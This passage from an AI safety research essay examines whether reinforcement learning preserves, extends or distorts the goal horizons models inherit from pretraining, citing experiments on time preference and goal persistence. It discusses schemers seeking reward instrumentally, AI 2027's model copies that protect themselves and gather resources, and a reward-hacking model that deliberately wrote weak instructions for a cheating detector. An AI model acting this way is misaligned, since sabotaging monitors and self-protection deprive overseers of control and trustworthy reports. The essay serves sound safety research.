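The proof that the ideal solution preserves relative frequencies applies to outputs. A goal isn't an output, and two goals may lead to exactly the same text. Extending the result to goals requires a further assumption about how training changes what lies behind the text. Marks and colleagues describe one such assumption, which treats fine-tuning as conditioning in the sense of probability theory:

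new odds = old odds × (probability of the rewarded output under one goal / its probability under the other)

If both goals make the rewarded output equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Marks and colleagues think this view is somewhat too strong. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's unfinished message that assigned the model a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if tails. Asked only to continue the user's text, the model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The base model usually gave each about 50%. Later training had therefore changed the model's predictions outside the assistant's own words, as well as selecting which character speaks for the assistant.

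Even for outputs, ordinary training can fail to preserve the original proportions. In the simple learner that Sinha and colleagues studied, training reinforces the more common of two equally rewarded outputs more strongly. If two correct outputs start at 27% and 3%, their 9 to 1 ratio grows to about 37 to 1 by the time wrong answers have fallen from 70% to 10%. If goals behave the same way, RL would exaggerate a model's horizon prior, making whichever type of goal was already more common, bounded or long-range, even more dominant.

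The odds can also drift at random. If each of 500 updates is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by 1.02, a typical run changes them by a factor of about 1.6, so odds that start at 9 to 1 usually end between 6 to 1 and 14 to 1. With random changes of 10% per update, the usual range is from about even to 76 to 1. More updates widen the range without favoring either side, so the prior would predict the average result better than the result of any single run.

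Some kinds of drift have a direction, such as toward shorter horizons. A schemer reasons from a distant goal to the conclusion that it should seek reward now. If that conclusion is correct in every episode, reasoning from the distant goal never changes what the model does, and training may gradually remove it. The model would then seek reward for its own sake. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* distinguishes this tendency for a means to become an end from the influence of pretraining. It predicts that stronger selection will eventually overwhelm pretraining priors, while the tendency persists. This prediction conflicts with the inheritance argument if many competing goals earn different rewards, but it doesn't refute the argument for goals that earn exactly the same reward, because selection can't separate them.

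There is some experimental evidence that early goals persist. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents from scratch to reach colored shapes in small mazes. Some agents trained on one goal, such as a red cross, for 3 million steps. Others did the same, then trained on a second goal for another 3 million steps. Brown and Young tested the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair.

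The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though training had rewarded only one object at a time. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. After training on a second goal, agents still valued features of the first, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for it, and they learned much less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of the stages could substantially change the result.

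The maze experiment suggests that RL is unlikely to replace a goal that already earns reward. If a model starts RL with the goal of getting the user's problem solved, and that goal has no time limit, rewarding the model for solving problems could strengthen the goal without adding a limit. But the maze agents learned goals based on colors and shapes, not time horizons, and they had no pretraining on text. Both training stages were also the same length, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the second is far longer.

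Goals may change again after RL ends. Redwood Research suggests that a model that reflects on its goals during deployment may drift toward longer-term ones, since a short-term goal such as maximizing current reward gives it little reason to preserve that goal. A minor long-term goal could also gain influence once the model has satisfied its short-term ones. Models could pass such changes on through shared memory or further training. Carlsmith is more doubtful, noting that people who reflect on their goals still often choose short-term ones. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that reflection is the most important omission from the original framework.

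### Longer tasks and longer goals

Developers increasingly train agents on long tasks, which penalizes goals with horizons that are too short. An agent that optimizes only for the next ten minutes will do poorly if its reward depends on the state of a project at the end of the month. This penalty doesn't apply to goals that extend past the end of the month, so longer episodes can make very long-horizon goals more common without directly rewarding them.

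The table uses invented starting shares and assumes that training eliminates every goal shorter than the episode and preserves the odds among the rest.

| How far the goal reaches | Before RL | After minute-long episodes | After day-long episodes | After month-long episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minute | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| A day | 30% | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| A month | 15% | 15% | 30% | 75% |
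| Several years | 5% | 5% | 10% | 25% |

As episodes lengthen from a minute to a month, the share of goals that reach several years ahead grows from 5% to 25%, even though no episode lasts that long. The share that outlast the episode falls from 50% to 25%, because more goals fit within it. Whether longer tasks are more dangerous therefore depends on whether the concern is any goal that outlasts the episode or only goals that reach far into the future.

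This gives a more definite basis for Carlsmith's hazy intuition that longer episodes encourage beyond-episode goals. But the calculation applies only if long tasks require long-term goals, and they may not. An agent could finish a month-long software project by fixing one failing test after another, using its files and notes to keep track of progress. Developers can also divide a project into subtasks and reward each one separately, so that no episode lasts a month.

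Evidence from RL on longer tasks doesn't show that RL extends a model's goals or planning. Zhu and colleagues' agents improved largely by recovering better from mistakes, and RL made Shen and colleagues' chess models stronger without making them look further ahead. But the agents' tasks lasted at most 70 turns, and the chess models were small. A large model that manages a project for weeks may need a longer planning horizon, though not necessarily a longer goal horizon.

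The length of an episode can also be ambiguous to the model. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which may be one conversation or several conversations together. In deployment, where there may be no reward, a model could treat its whole deployment as one episode. A goal limited to one episode in training would then cover months of activity. Carlsmith raises a similar problem about units of time. If a model learned to finish tasks within 100 clicks, those clicks might take five minutes in training but several weeks with a slow user.

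Carlsmith counts a long-range goal as beyond-episode even when developers train for it by rewarding work that seems likely to have good results years later, because training responds to the evaluators' forecast and not to the later events. Such forecasts are also imprecise. An evaluator may judge that a plan would make a company successful in three years but miss the harm it would do to others, so training may not distinguish a model that would avoid the harm from one that wouldn't.

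In the opposite approach, developers would judge and reward each action as the model takes it, to encourage the model to care about one action at a time. Redwood Research describes such a training method and suggests that the model could still do long tasks if developers told it in deployment that the reward for each action now equals the reward for the whole task. Even a model that cared only about its current action would then do best by working toward the final result. This depends on training the model to care only about the current action, instead of giving it a mixture of motivations.

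### Inheritance under heavier training

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect models to keep drawing on characters learned from text. First, later training may teach little that is fundamentally new. Second, pretraining has already taught the network to simulate people who pursue all sorts of goals, so reusing an existing character is an easy way to fit the training data. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

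Heavier RL could weaken both reasons. Marks and colleagues expect a massive increase in later training to provide more opportunities to learn goal-directed behavior that belongs to no character. Game-playing networks that learned superhuman chess and Go entirely through RL show that such behavior can arise without text. However, Marks and colleagues didn't find that their model became less accurate during 2025, when later training grew substantially. They think it could plausibly remain as useful as it is now or become much less useful.

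*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* is more pessimistic, arguing that a model's character can drift unpredictably when RL uses as much compute as pretraining and very different data. It also predicts that outcome-based rewards will favor reasoning about which actions lead to which results, and that capable models that reason this way will acquire resources and protect themselves. That would make a model plan further ahead and perhaps give it longer-term goals. But RL's share of training compute alone can't show how much RL changes a model.

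AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in 2025, describes how inherited goals might change. Developers first train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest. Heavy training on long tasks then distorts this character without replacing it. At first, the model gathers information and resources to help its users. Because these habits are useful in nearly every task, the model gradually stops connecting them to helping, and they become goals in themselves. This could remove a time limit on the model's goals, since a model that values resources for their own sake, rather than for finishing a task, has no reason to stop gathering them when the task is done.

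The scenario also gives individual copies shorter goal horizons than the group. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, because it happens routinely in their work, but the group protects itself and expands its influence, much as a company does while its employees come and go. A test of one copy could therefore find a short horizon even though the copies together were pursuing a much longer-term goal.

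Some researchers expect RL to build on the goal-directed behavior that models learn from text instead of creating agency from nothing. If so, models may keep some human-like features however capable they become. Critics reply that characters in text will have little influence on how very capable models behave. They note that the exact wording of a prompt matters less than it used to, as one would expect if RL had moved models away from their pretraining data. But RL could also have caused this change by strengthening one character, which now responds to requests much as a person would.

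These positions disagree mainly about how strong the pretrained prior and the pressure from RL are. If a helpful character already earns nearly all the available reward, RL puts little pressure on its goal horizon, and the model will likely keep the horizon it learned in pretraining. If many tasks reward behavior that the character would avoid, or if new motivations earn more reward, the prior will matter less as RL increases.

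### Measurements of time preference

The most direct test would measure one model's goal horizon after pretraining, after instruction tuning and at several points during RL. A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that does this, even for simple choices about money. Existing studies mostly test finished models, and their results vary widely.

Early studies found that language models strongly favored sooner rewards over later ones. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated yearly discount rates for GPT of 1.7 to 1.9 in languages whose grammar marks the future weakly, and 1.9 to 2.2 in languages that mark it strongly. At a rate of 1.8, $100 in a year is worth about $36 now. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested delays from one month to 50 years and found that every model discounted the future more steeply than people do.

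More recent results point the other way. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The answers give a discount rate k in the formula

value now = amount / (1 + k × days of delay)

Tests of language models have found daily discount rates below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. $100 due in 30 days is worth $87 today at a rate of 0.005 and $72 at the human rate. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found typical rates between 0.0003 and 0.006 in seven recent models.

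Developers used more RL over the same period, but they also built larger models and changed nearly everything else about training. The early and recent studies also used different questions and delays. The shift toward patience is therefore weak evidence about what RL does.

These preferences also change easily. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, adding language about pressure to a fresh conversation raised the discount rate 2.8-fold on average, although three of the seven models didn't change. Adding the same language after the model had answered raised the rate 12.6-fold. For a model with a rate of 0.001, that larger increase would lower the present value of $100 in 30 days from $97 to $73, close to the human figure. If one message can change the answer this much, a difference between two checkpoints could easily come from how each one responds to the prompt's wording.

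*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve like the formula above, and that this kind of curve fitted larger models better. The paper interprets this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future. A hyperbolic curve falls more slowly at long delays than an exponential one. If a sum delayed by one year is worth 45% of its face value on both curves, a ten-year delay reduces it to about 8% on the hyperbolic curve and about 0.03% on the exponential one. But the shape alone doesn't show how patient a model is, because a hyperbolic curve can also be very steep.

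*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closest to comparing training stages, because it tested both ordinary chat models and "thinking" variants trained to reason at length. Most of the models, including several thinking variants, had no consistent discounting pattern, so a single discount rate would not describe them well. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that writing out reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

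Another experiment tested whether models take a stated deadline into account. Each of 960 prompts offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline between one and five years away, only the six-month option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time. For the others, an apparent preference for the future may reflect a failure to use the deadline.

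A model's choices can imply a consistent discount rate without revealing its goal horizon. *EconEvals* (2025), for instance, has the model choose between money now and money later on behalf of a user. A model could give patient answers by applying what it learned about interest rates, even if it has no goal that outlasts the conversation. A model with a long-range goal might still recommend taking the money now.

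Actions that pay off only in later episodes would be better evidence. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* describes a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward. When they asked it to write instructions for a classifier that detects such cheating, it deliberately wrote weak ones. The classifier would not be used in that episode, so the model had nothing to gain within it. This is a single example from a model trained to cheat, but it shows what a beyond-episode goal could look like.

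Honest tests could measure whether goal horizons survive RL. Researchers could offer each checkpoint of an RL run an immediate high reward for an action that would clearly lead developers to retrain or withdraw the model, and vary how soon they would do so. A model whose goals covered only the current episode would accept every time, while one with a longer horizon would refuse whenever the consequences fell within it. The model would have to believe the offer, which researchers could encourage by fine-tuning it on documents about the fictional situation, as Højmark and colleagues did for beliefs about graders.

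Rios-Sialer and colleagues found internal activity in Qwen3-4B-Instruct that separates short-term from long-term choices. Adding to this activity made long-term completions about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones. As a complementary test, researchers could look for the same activity in the base model and in later RL checkpoints to see whether RL preserves, strengthens or replaces it. To learn whether heavier RL matters, they would need to start several runs from the same base model, vary the amount of RL and the length of the episodes separately, and repeat each run to distinguish a real trend from random drift.
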